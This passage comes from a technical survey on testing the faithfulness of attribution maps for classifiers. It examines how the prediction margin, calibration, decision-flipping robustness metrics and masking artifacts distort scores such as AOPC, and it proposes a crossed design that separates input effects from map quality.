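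Shifting the explanation's own mask to random positions in the image would give a closer match, because it keeps the mask's size, outline and number of separate pieces. Another option is to divide the image into large blocks and build both the map's mask and the random one from whole blocks. For text, ICE matches only the number of words, but a phrase may be easier for the model to process than the same number of scattered words. A rationale that consists of one phrase should therefore be compared with random phrases of the same length.

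A shifted mask has the same shape as the explanation but covers different content. Photographers tend to put objects in the centre, so a shifted mask will often land on the background, and almost any map that favours the centre would beat it. The tester can also compare the explanation with a fixed central mask of the same size. If the explanation cannot beat that mask, its advantage over the shifted ones may come only from covering the centre, where objects usually are.

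## Changing the measured output: recalibrated probabilities and smallest decision-flipping changes

Normalization and reference rankings correct a score after the tester has recorded the probabilities. The tester can also change what they record. They can recalibrate the classifier's probabilities, which often makes them less extreme, or ignore probabilities and measure the smallest change to the input that flips the decision.

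### Temperature scaling

Probability calibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. Of all predictions with a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent should be correct. The most widely used method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T), summed over all classes j.

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the correct classes of held-out examples the highest likelihood. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme.

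Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps their order, so every input keeps its predicted class. Inputs whose two leading classes tie still tie, so the decision boundary does not move, but the drops in probability change. The table shows the drop from masking the strongest region of each input, which lowers the near input's logit from 1 to −2 and the far input's from 6 to 3.

| Temperature | Drop, near | Drop, far | Ratio |
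|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.863 | 0.002 | 350 |
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.045 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.243 | 0.150 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 1.05 |

At a high temperature, both inputs lie on the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid curve. Removing evidence c then lowers the probability by about c/(4T) for both inputs, so the drops are almost equal, as logit drops are in this additive example. At a very low temperature, the curve is almost a step, so the test measures only whether the prediction flipped.

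Setting the temperature to 3 changes the perfect map's AOPC from 0.683 to 0.347 on the near input and from 0.270 to 0.276 on the far one. The near input's worst order now scores 0.250, so it no longer exceeds the far input's best.

However, developers choose the temperature to make the probabilities accurate, not to make inputs equally sensitive. If the small classifier's probabilities are already accurate, T stays at 1 and the ratio stays at 14. If the classifier is underconfident, recalibration makes the distortion worse. For example, a temperature of 0.829, the value fitted for the colonoscopy network, would raise the ratio to 27. Temperature scaling therefore reduces the effect of the margin only for overconfident classifiers, and even then some of the effect remains.

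With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change which of two masks produces the larger drop in probability. Suppose one mask leaves logits of 2, 1.9 and −10, and another leaves 2, 0.9 and 0.9. The first class has a probability of 0.525 under the first mask and 0.600 under the second. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.504 and 0.419, so the second mask now appears more damaging, although the first class still has the highest probability under both masks.

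### Recalibrating for masked inputs

A temperature that suits intact inputs may not suit masked ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, propose ReCalX, which uses a different temperature for each level of masking:

1. Divide the share of masked features, from 0 to 100 percent, into ten equal ranges.
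2. Take 200 labelled inputs and create ten randomly masked versions of each for every range.
3. For each range, find the temperature that minimises the classifier's loss on these 2,000 masked inputs.
4. When computing an explanation, apply the temperature for the share of the input that is masked.

They measured calibration error as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive those probabilities. For example, a two-class classifier that always reports 0.95 and is right 80 percent of the time has an error of 0.14. They estimated the error on at least 5,000 new inputs at each masking level. The table gives the error at the worst masking level for four ImageNet classifiers, with masked pixels set to zero.

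| Network | Original | One temperature, fitted on intact images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the worst error for ViT, a vision transformer, and in seven of eight tests on tabular data, which paired two networks with four datasets. ReCalX lowered the worst error in every test, by 7 to 92 percent in the tabular ones. The error usually grew with the share of masked features, but for ResNet50 it was largest under light masking, so no single temperature rule would suit every network.

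The theory behind ReCalX concerns how much a set of features S helps the classifier. Decker and colleagues define its predictive power as the fall in the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p for the correct class, when the classifier sees S instead of a fully masked input. They prove that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

The bias is the divergence between the true class frequencies and the prediction for a fully masked input. The information term is the mutual information between the correct class and the classifier's output when given only the features in S. Miscalibration can therefore make an informative set of features look less useful than it is.

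A second theorem covers the explanation of a single input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual attribution map and the one a perfectly calibrated model would give is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

This bound is too loose to be useful. At 95 percent confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference between two maps of these values cannot exceed 4. The support for ReCalX therefore comes from the first theorem and the experiments.

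Decker and colleagues ranked the features of tabular datasets by their average Shapley values, removed the top ones and retrained the network. On an electricity-price dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33 percent with the ReCalX ranking and 24 percent with the original one. Retraining shows which features a new network needs, but the original network may have used different ones. ReCalX also made explanations more stable under tiny changes to the input. For DenseNet121 with zero fill, it reduced the average change in KernelSHAP maps from 1.465 to 1.125.

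*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier and shorter paper, compared Shapley values with the image regions that people consider important. Recalibration raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 for ViT. It raised the share of positive attribution inside the box around the object by only one to two and a half percentage points. Both measures test plausibility more than faithfulness.

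ReCalX aims to produce better explanations, and these experiments do not test whether it makes masking scores depend less on the margin. It might, judging by the shape of the sigmoid curve, but only where the fitted temperatures are above 1.

Using ReCalX inside a masking test would also create a new problem, because the temperature changes when the input is masked. Suppose it is 1 for intact inputs and 3 when one region is masked. Masking a region that contributes nothing would then lower the near input's probability from 0.731 to 0.583 and the far input's from 0.998 to 0.881, drops of 0.148 and 0.117 that come entirely from the temperature change. These drops are the same for every map of a given input, so subtracting a random baseline would remove them. They would, however, distort comparisons of raw scores between inputs. Using one temperature for all masking levels avoids this but makes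 calibration poorer.

### Deletion scores before and after calibration

*Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022), the forerunner of ReCalX, used the deletion test to judge whether recalibration improves explanations. Scafarto and colleagues recalibrated five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 or on photographs of food or birds. They used temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that can change the predicted class. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.04.

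They computed attribution maps before and after recalibration for 2,500 images per dataset. The maps changed most for RISE and for Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation, which looks for the smallest mask that lowers the score most. Both methods work from the output probabilities, and their deletion areas also improved most. The two gradient-based methods changed little. The share of images on which a method beat random deletion rose in all but one case.

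Because the original networks were more confident, Scafarto and colleagues rescaled every deletion curve to start at 1, but temperature still affects the rescaled score. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 doesn't change the maps, yet the rescaled deletion area for the perfect map of the near input rises from 0.066 to 0.404, which looks much worse. For the far input, it falls from 0.730 to 0.686, which looks better. A better score after recalibration can therefore come from the test rather than from better maps.

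Scafarto and colleagues checked for such a bias by deleting regions at random and found similar curves before and after recalibration. This makes a large overall bias less likely, but changes in opposite directions for borderline and confident images could cancel out in the average.

They also tried a range of temperatures for meaningful perturbation on two CIFAR-100 networks. The deletion area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network, which they interpret as a link between calibration and faithfulness. However, the area can also have a minimum at an intermediate temperature when the map stays the same. The perfect map of the far input has a rescaled area of 0.793 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.730 at 1, 0.679 at 2, 0.686 at 3 and 0.826 at 10. The sigmoid curve alone does not explain why the minimum falls at the calibrated temperature in both networks, so the result is still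 some evidence for their interpretation. A cleaner test would score the maps from before and after recalibration with the same output, such as the original network's logits.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

Masking tests fix how much of the input changes and measure the effect on the output. *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reverses this by holding the highlighted features fixed and looking for the smallest change to the other features that alters the predicted class. It measures the change by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A higher score is better, because if the explanation contains the features the classifier relies on, the others have little influence and only a large change to them can flip the decision. Explanations must be the same size for a fair comparison, since fixing more features can raise the score but cannot lower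 it.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) defines a more general quantity, Robustness-S, as the smallest change within a set of features S that flips the prediction. The paper computes it for the highlighted features, where lower is better, and for all the others, where higher is better and the value is the same as c-Eval. The aim is to avoid the bias that comes from choosing a fill value for masked features. For example, filling with black leaves a black dog unchanged, so the dog would appear unimportant in a masking test.

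If all features may change, the size of the smallest change that flips the decision is the input's distance to the decision boundary. Raw values of both metrics therefore depend directly on this distance.

### How a ratio removes the margin

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate the smallest change exactly. Let m be the margin and w the vector of weights, and write w_S for the weights of the features in S. A change δ to those features reaches the boundary when it lowers the logit by m, so w_S · δ = −m. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of w_S · δ is at most ‖w_S‖ × ‖δ‖. It follows that

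‖δ‖ ≥ m / ‖w_S‖,

and the change δ = −m w_S / ‖w_S‖² reaches this limit. (Any slightly larger change flips the prediction.) With all features free to change, the smallest change is m/‖w‖. Dividing the restricted change by the unrestricted one gives

(m / ‖w_S‖) / (m / ‖w‖) = ‖w‖ / ‖w_S‖.

The margin cancels, so the ratio depends only on the weights.

In the small classifier, let each region be one feature with a value of 1 and a weight of 3, 2 or 1. The table shows both metrics when the explanation highlights a single region.

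| Highlighted region | c-Eval, near | c-Eval, far | c-Eval ratio, either input | Robustness of region, near | Robustness of region, far | Robustness ratio, either input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.447 | 2.683 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 1.897 | 1.18 | 0.500 | 3.000 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 0.277 | 1.664 | 1.04 | 1.000 | 6.000 | 3.74 |

Every raw value is six times as large on the far input because its margin is six times as large. Higher is better for c-Eval, so the far input's worst explanation scores better than the near input's best. The near input scores better on the robustness of the highlighted region, where lower is better. The same explanations therefore look better on confident inputs under c-Eval but worse under the robustness measure.

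Averaging raw c-Eval values also gives more weight to inputs the model classifies confidently, whereas averaging probability drops usually gives them less. Suppose method A highlights the best region on the input near the decision boundary and the worst region on the input far from it, and method B does the opposite. Method A's average c-Eval is 1.06 and method B's is 1.48, but their average ratios are equal.

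Vu and colleagues report the ratio in their main experiments because the smallest change varies so much between inputs. Hsieh and colleagues average the raw values. For a single input, the ranking of explanations is the same either way.

Even with the margin removed, perfect explanations can have different ratios. If all three weights are 2, the highest c-Eval ratio for one highlighted region is 1.22 instead of 1.67, because no region has more weight than the others.

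Both metrics also measure something different from a masking test. Masking a feature removes its contribution, which is its weight times its value, while the smallest change depends only on the weight. If the strongest region had a weight of 0.3 and a value of 10, it would still contribute 3, but both metrics would rank it last. A black pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing in a linear model, yet turning it white may change a 7 into a 9. Hsieh and colleagues consider sensitivity to such pixels an advantage, but it means a faithful map of contributions can score badly.

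### Results for images and text

Finding the smallest change takes too much computation for a deep network, so both groups search for it with adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for small changes that flip a classifier's decision. An attack can miss the smallest change, so the size of the change it finds is only an upper bound.

In one example, Vu and colleagues explained why the Inception-v3 network labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". LIME's explanation had a c-Eval score of 0.630, compared with 0.615 for a square of the same size in the centre of the image. Computing c-Eval with two faster attacks gave LIME scores of 1.312 and 0.980, again slightly above those of the central square. The choice of attack therefore changed the score far more than the choice of explanation did.

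They then compared eight attribution methods on 1,000 MNIST digits, and four of them on 700 photographs from Caltech101. The ranking mostly matched their expectations from earlier studies. SHAP scored exceptionally well on every dataset, and the closing discussion of *c-Eval* gives the example of a digit 4 where only SHAP highlighted the black gap at the top, which would turn the 4 into a 0 if filled.

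Hsieh and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, ImageNet and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic. They varied the share of highlighted features in the images from 5 to 45 percent, averaged the smallest changes over 100 examples and computed the area under the resulting curve. Their method, Greedy-AS, builds explanations by choosing the features that most improve these scores. The table shows some of their results.

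| Method | MNIST, other features (higher is better) | MNIST, highlighted features (lower is better) | ImageNet, other features (higher is better) | ImageNet, highlighted features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 78.6 | 176.6 | 21.6 | 158.0 |
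| Random | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

Greedy-AS did best on both measures on all three datasets, as expected of a method designed to optimise them. The plain gradient also did well, and Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this is because it does not assume a fill value. The linear derivation offers a more direct reason. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, and the features with the largest weights are optimal on both measures.

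SHAP performed close to random on ImageNet and worse than the gradient on MNIST, although it had the best c-Eval results. The two studies used different networks, attacks and explanation sizes, and one averaged ratios while the other averaged raw values. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so neither result establishes how good SHAP is.

On ImageNet, meaningful perturbation did better than the random baseline when the features it had not highlighted could change, but nearly three times worse when only the highlighted features could change. This reversal cannot happen for a single input to a two-class linear classifier, because the squared norms of the weights on the highlighted features and on the remaining features add up to ‖w‖², so a set that does better on one measure also does better on the other. Either the network was far from linear, or a few images with very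 large values dominated the average.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise the measure for highlighted features because it reflects how easily small changes fool the network. For each dataset, they trained one accurate network and another for only an epoch or two (83.9 and 56.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10). The accurate networks had much lower, and so apparently better, scores. This fits the derivation, in which the raw value depends on the margin and the weights, both of which change with training. The paper compares raw values, but dividing by the unrestricted change would remove any difference that affects both changes in the same proportion.

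They also object that the measure favours Greedy-AS and takes too long to compute for their chest X-rays. They propose testing instead whether attribution maps stay similar when the input and its logit change slightly. A method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect score, so this test cannot replace a measure of faithfulness.

### Why the margin may not cancel in deep networks

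Vu and colleagues checked whether deep networks behave like linear ones near an image. In a linear classifier with two classes, the three smallest changes satisfy

1/(all features)² = 1/(highlighted features)² + 1/(other features)².

For one photograph, the unrestricted change calculated from the two restricted ones was close to the change the attack found directly. This held for Inception-v3, VGG19 and ResNet50. The result supports using the ratio on that photograph but does not test whether the ratio stays the same as the margin varies.

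A curved decision boundary can make the ratio depend on the margin. Suppose that changing two features by a and b turns a logit of m into m − a − b². The smallest change that reaches the boundary is m using only the first feature and √m using only the second. With a margin of 0.25, dividing these by the smallest unrestricted change gives ratios of 1 and 2, so the first feature looks more important. With a margin of 4, the ratios are 2.07 and 1.03, so the second looks more important. This reversal may correctly describe how the classifier behaves at different distances from the boundary.

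The same problem can arise even in a linear classifier if there are more than two classes. Suppose the prediction can switch to one rival class, 1 unit away, only by changing feature A, and to another, 2 units away, only by changing feature B. If the explanation highlights A, the c-Eval ratio is 2. If the second rival were 10 units away, the ratio would be 10, although the weights and the explanation are the same. The margin cancels only if the same rival is closest whether or not the highlighted features are held fixed.

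The limits on pixel values matter too. If each region's value must stay between 0 and 1, changing the strongest region can lower the logit by at most 3. This is enough to flip the decision for the near input but not for the far one, so the far input's restricted change is infinite.

Small distances make the linear approximation more accurate, but the changes can be too faint to remove any visible part of the dog. A change of 0.63, spread evenly over a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for Inception-v3, alters each value by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The metric may therefore show which pixels are most vulnerable to faint noise rather than which ones contain the evidence for "dog".

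Vu and colleagues also checked whether c-Eval works on networks trained to resist small malicious changes. They trained two such networks on MNIST, and the attack still found a change that flipped the prediction for every image tested. Across 4,000 images, the c-Evals of LIME explanations on an ordinary network correlated at about 0.76 with those on each resistant network. Vu and colleagues conclude that the metric can be used on resistant networks. However, raw c-Evals could correlate even if the explanations were poor, because an image far from the boundary in one network may also be far from it in another, so correlating the ratios would be a better test.

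The attack can distort the ratio if it comes closer to the true minimum in one search than in the other. Holding features fixed cannot make the smallest change smaller, so a ratio below 1 proves that the unrestricted search missed a smaller change. Starting the unrestricted search from the best restricted solution would prevent such ratios, but both searches could still miss the true minimum by different amounts.

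## Testing a metric with explanations of known quality

We can test corrections on the small classifier because we know its true attribution map. For a deep network, the true map is usually unknown, but a researcher can still run a calibration study by constructing several maps whose order of quality is known and checking whether a metric ranks them correctly.

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) test metrics without maps of known quality. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks that a metric's scores stay stable under small changes and shift under disruptive ones, as Eiras-Franco and colleagues did for the QGE. But a score that measured only the margin could also pass, because small changes barely move the margin and disruptive ones move it a lot. A calibration study is stricter, because the scores have to follow the quality of the maps.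 In the simplest version, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* credits to Chan and colleagues, researchers count how often a metric rates a faithful explanation better than a random one.

### Good maps with added noise

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, created a longer ranking by mixing random noise into maps from established attribution methods. They used six noise levels, usually 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. More noise should make a map worse, so the noise levels give the correct order.

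They compared four metrics, all of which record how far accuracy falls:

- Fidelity removes every highlighted part. A second version keeps only the highlighted parts.
- ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) first retrains the network on inputs without the highlighted parts, so that masked inputs are familiar. The pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the class.
- R-Fidelity removes a random share of the highlighted parts, which keeps the input closer to a natural one.
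- F-Fidelity, their own metric, fine-tunes a copy of the network on randomly masked inputs and never removes more than it removed in that training.

Suppose the fine-tuning masks up to 10 percent of a 1,024-pixel image, and a map highlights 400 pixels. If the share to remove is one half, R-Fidelity removes 200 of the highlighted pixels, while F-Fidelity stops at 102, which is 10 percent of the image.

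Zheng and colleagues varied the size of the highlighted area from 5 to 95 percent of the input, summarised each metric's results over all sizes, and computed Spearman's correlation with the correct order. In the table, 1 means the metric's order matched the correct one exactly, and −1 means it was exactly reversed. The published correlations for removal have the opposite sign. Boiler is a set of sensor recordings for detecting mechanical faults.

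| Dataset, starting maps and test | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared, removal | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM, removal | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared, removal | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM, removal | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, Integrated Gradients, removal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
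| Boiler, Integrated Gradients, keeping only highlighted parts | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the others in every row. Plain Fidelity was almost perfect on two text datasets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because text models are more robust to missing words. They recommend checking how fast a model's accuracy falls under random masking, and using F-Fidelity only when accuracy falls quickly.

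The Grad-CAM results on CIFAR-100 are the most surprising, because Fidelity and ROAR gave noisier maps better scores. Zheng and colleagues attribute Fidelity's failures to unfamiliar masked images, and ROAR's to leaked class information and poor convergence. The noise itself may also have contributed. Grad-CAM highlights compact areas, and adding noise scatters the highlighted pixels. Wang and Wang found that scattered masking can do more damage than compact masking, so each increase in noise probably strengthened this artifact while lowering the map's quality. Shuffling whole blocks of pixels would lower the quality without scattering the mask as much.

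The correct order also depends on a good starting map. Adding noise does not worsen a map that is no better than random, and it improves a map that ranks the pixels backwards.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't measure sample sensitivity, because every version of a map is scored on the same inputs, so differences between inputs cancel out of the ranking. Raw AOPC would pass this test on the small classifier, since the best order averages 0.476 over the near and far inputs and the worst order averages 0.352. Yet the near input's worst order still scores almost twice as high as the far input's best order.

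The problem is even harder to see when the test records accuracy. Masking the strongest region changes the predicted class of the input near the decision boundary but not of the far one, so only the near input affects the score at that step.

### A network with hand-set weights

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did not need a good starting map because they built a network whose true attribution map is known. Designing only the data is not enough, because a trained network may ignore some of the informative features. In one of their tests, a trained network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the image, although the objects in the centre were just as informative. The synthetic time series with planted patterns have the same weakness.

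They therefore set the network's weights by hand. Each image contains patches in several colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and it works as follows:

1. For each colour value, it calculates ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, the result is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise.
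2. It subtracts the result for i = N from the result for i = N − 1, which leaves 1 only if x is exactly N.
3. It adds the three results for red, green and blue and subtracts 2. The total is positive only if all three values match the colour it is looking for.
4. It counts the matching pixels for each colour and uses the counts as logits.

The true map therefore gives equal positive weight to every pixel of the winning colour, negative weight to every pixel of a rival colour, and zero weight to the background.

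Zhang and colleagues also built a version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. Extra channels respond to any colour that is neither the background nor one of the target colours, and random connections carry their signal into the pixel counts. This imitates a masking artifact, and the researcher can switch it on or off. They ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with the true map and correlated that ranking with the one from each metric:

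| Metric | Network with artifact | Network without artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N correlates the total attribution of a set of pixels with the output change from removing them. The artifact lowered all three metrics' correlations and made insertion useless. But deletion's correlation was only 0.61 even without the artifact, so something else must also lower its correlation with the explanations' known quality.

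Saturation could be part of the reason. If the pixel counts enter the softmax function unscaled, a colour that leads by 20 pixels has a margin of 20, and the probability stays near 1 until masking has removed almost the whole lead. The reference ranking may also contribute, because it uses the sizes of the attribution scores, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. Zhang and colleagues did not test either possibility. Their network would suit such a test, since adding pixels of the winning colour raises the margin by a known amount.

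A hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one. Failing on such a simple task is strong evidence against an attribution method or a metric, but passing is weak evidence in its favour.

### Masking artifacts as the main suspect

Most researchers who study why masking tests fail blame artifacts and do not consider the margin. The evidence for artifacts is good. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels and showed examples where the prediction changed even though most of the image was still visible. In their comparison of four networks, deleting pixels often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones.

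The proposed alternative uses an image generator to repaint the highlighted area as the runner-up class, and counts a success only if the network then predicts that class. The repainted image looks more natural, but the margin probably still matters, because an image with a close runner-up should need less repainting to change the prediction.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that, for linear models, the fill can also determine which attribution method scores best. Methods such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients have the best possible deletion score when features are replaced with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have it when uniform noise is added. This happens because zeroing a feature removes its weight times its value, while the effect of noise depends only on the weight, as does the size of the smallest change that flips the decision.

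The paper also looked for a fill that removes information without making the image unnatural. It measured removal by the fall in the logits, and unnaturalness by the distance in the network's feature space to the nearest ordinary image. None of the common fills did well on both. Rankings from insertion were more stable across fills than those from deletion, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, so this stability is little reason to trust them. Comparing the two masking orders did not fully stabilise the rankings.

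With most fills, the network classified even an image containing only the fill with high confidence. The paper therefore proposes a fill tailored to each network, an image generated so that the features entering the last layer are all zero. This fill improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

### Random maps as a test of the fill

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) replace the masked parts of an input with the same parts of an adversarial copy. They make the copy by changing the input in small steps that increase the network's error. The changes are just large enough that replacing the whole input with the copy reduces accuracy to about chance. They compared this method, Adversarial Information Masking, with filling the masked parts with zeros and with values interpolated from their neighbours, on images, sounds and recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG).

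In one test, Hsieh, Fang and Wei ranked the inputs with random maps and masked them in order, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. They divided the average gap in accuracy between the two orders by the total fall in accuracy when everything is masked. A random map contains no information, so the result should be close to zero. AIM's results were generally closer to zero than those of the other two fills, which they interpret as less bias.

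This test is a weak check for artifacts. Both halves of a random ranking are random sets of parts, so the expected gap between them is zero for any fill, however severe its artifacts, provided that each input gets a fresh random map. The measured gap is mostly chance variation, and dividing it by the accuracy drop under full masking magnifies it when that drop is small. A chance gap of 0.01 becomes 0.0125 if full masking lowers accuracy by 0.8, but 0.05 if it lowers accuracy by only 0.2. AIM's fill is strong by design, so its divisor is large. The average drop under random masking would be a better measure of artifacts, although it also includes the loss of real evidence.

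A second test measured how consistently the two masking orders rank the attribution methods. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. Hsieh, Fang and Wei caution that consistency does not prove that a masking method is unbiased, since interpolation can be consistent simply because it leaves useful information in place.

The choice of fill also changed which attribution method ranked first. In all six domains tested, the top method under AIM differed from the top method under each of the other two fills. For sound spectrograms, the methods that ranked first under the other two fills were among the worst under AIM.

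A linear classifier suggests why. The adversarial copy shifts every feature by the same amount ε in the harmful direction, so each feature lowers the logit by ε times the absolute value of its weight. The best possible map is therefore the absolute value of the gradient. Four of AIM's six winners were gradient maps of this kind, using absolute or squared values. AIM may therefore be biased towards such maps, just as filling with zeros is biased towards gradient × input. Deciding which fill is right would require maps of known quality, and Hsieh, Fang and Wei list tests with known relevant features as future work.

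### How artifacts and the margin combine

The margin determines how much an artifact affects the score, though researchers usually treat the two as separate problems. Suppose masking any region of the small classifier's input lowers the logit by 1.5 just because the masked input looks odd. The table gives the drop in probability.

| What masking removes | Near input | Far input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (artifact only) | 0.354 | 0.009 |
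| The strongest region, without an artifact | 0.612 | 0.045 |
| The strongest region, with the artifact | 0.702 | 0.180 |
| The same, minus the artifact-only drop | 0.348 | 0.171 |

The artifact flips the near input even when the masked region contributes nothing, because the input's logit falls from 1 to −0.5. The far input's logit falls from 6 to 4.5, and its probability hardly changes. A random map can therefore seem to mark important regions in borderline images. When a random mask flips an image, as in the examples from Cohen and colleagues, the cause could be a large artifact or a small margin. Kalita and Singh's theorem also applies to artifacts, which cannot flip an input whose margin exceeds √2 times the size of the logit changes they cause.

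Subtracting the artifact's own effect does not restore the original drops. It leaves 0.348 instead of 0.612 on the near input and 0.171 instead of 0.045 on the far one. On the far input, the artifact moves the logit towards the steep part of the sigmoid curve, where removing the strongest region lowers the probability more. Artifacts can therefore partly hide the effect of the margin. In logits, the subtraction is exact and leaves a drop of 3 for both inputs.

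Each problem needs its own remedy. Fine-tuning on masked inputs can shrink artifacts, but it doesn't change the sigmoid curve. Recording logits removes the curve's distortion, but the artifact of 1.5 stays in the score.

### Studies that come close

Testing for both problems requires varying the quality of the maps and the margin of the inputs independently. A search of arXiv found no study that does this, although several do part of it.

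*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small malicious changes. The resistant networks are much less confident. ResNet-50's average confidence, for example, was 0.89 with ordinary training and 0.56 with resistant training. Deletion scores were better for the resistant networks for every group of attribution methods, while insertion scores were better for the ordinary networks. For most methods, however, the maps of both kinds of network located the main object equally well. Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that the two metrics are biased because they follow the networks' confidence. But how well a map locates the object is only a rough guide to its quality, and the study compares networks rather than inputs.

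Florez-Zela comes closest, by comparing pedestrian detections of similar starting strength from two datasets. A gap between the datasets remained for D-RISE, but for EigenCAM it was not statistically significant in any range of starting strength. Without maps of known quality, we cannot tell whether the gap reflects worse explanations or more sensitive images.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* correlated the probability of each decision with the area under its deletion curve. For one model classifying Portuguese requests, the correlation was −0.38 before fine-tuning and 0.25 after. The paper concludes that confidence does not identify faithful explanations. That conclusion assumes that the area measures faithfulness equally well at every level of confidence, which is in doubt.

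### A crossed design

The following design is therefore a proposal. It scores maps of several known quality levels on inputs from every margin group, so that the effects of map quality and margin can be separated.

1. Compute the margin of every intact input, and divide the inputs into at least five groups by margin.
2. For each input, start from the best available map and degrade it in steps, for example by shuffling 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its blocks. Use several random shuffles at each step.
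3. Score every map with the metric under test, using at least two fills.
4. Measure each input's sensitivity separately, by masking random blocks and recording the drop.
5. Estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the input, the quality of the map, and the interaction between them.

With 500 inputs, five quality levels, ten shuffles and 20 masking steps, this takes about half a million runs of the classifier for each fill.

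The sensitivity measure in step 4 must not use the map under test. If a tester measured sensitivity by the drop after masking the map's own top region and divided AOPC by that drop, the best order on the near input would score 0.683/0.612, or 1.12, and the worst order would score 0.522/0.231, or 2.26. The worst order would score higher because masking its poorly chosen first region causes only a small drop, which makes the input look insensitive.

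For step 5, write the score of a map of quality q on input i as

score = overall mean + input effect + quality effect + interaction.

The near and far inputs, each with its best and worst order, form the smallest possible version of this design. The overall mean is 0.414. The input effect is plus or minus 0.188, positive for the near input, and the quality effect is plus or minus 0.062, positive for the best order. The remaining interaction is plus or minus 0.018. For the near input's best order, the sum 0.414 + 0.188 + 0.062 + 0.018 matches the score of 0.683 up to rounding.

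Each effect's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of the three squares. The input accounts for 89.5 percent, quality for 9.7 percent and the interaction for 0.8 percent. In this example, a raw AOPC score depends mostly on which input the tester chose.

The next table uses the same calculation to compare the proposed corrections. It covers all six masking orders on both inputs and treats each order as a separate quality level.

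| Score | Input | Quality | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC in probabilities | 94.1% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| AOPC divided by the total drop | 87.3% | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| Normalized AOPC | 1.8% | 85.7% | 12.5% |
| AOPC minus the random average | 0% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| AOPC minus the reversed order's score | 0% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| AOPC in logits | 0% | 100% | 0% |

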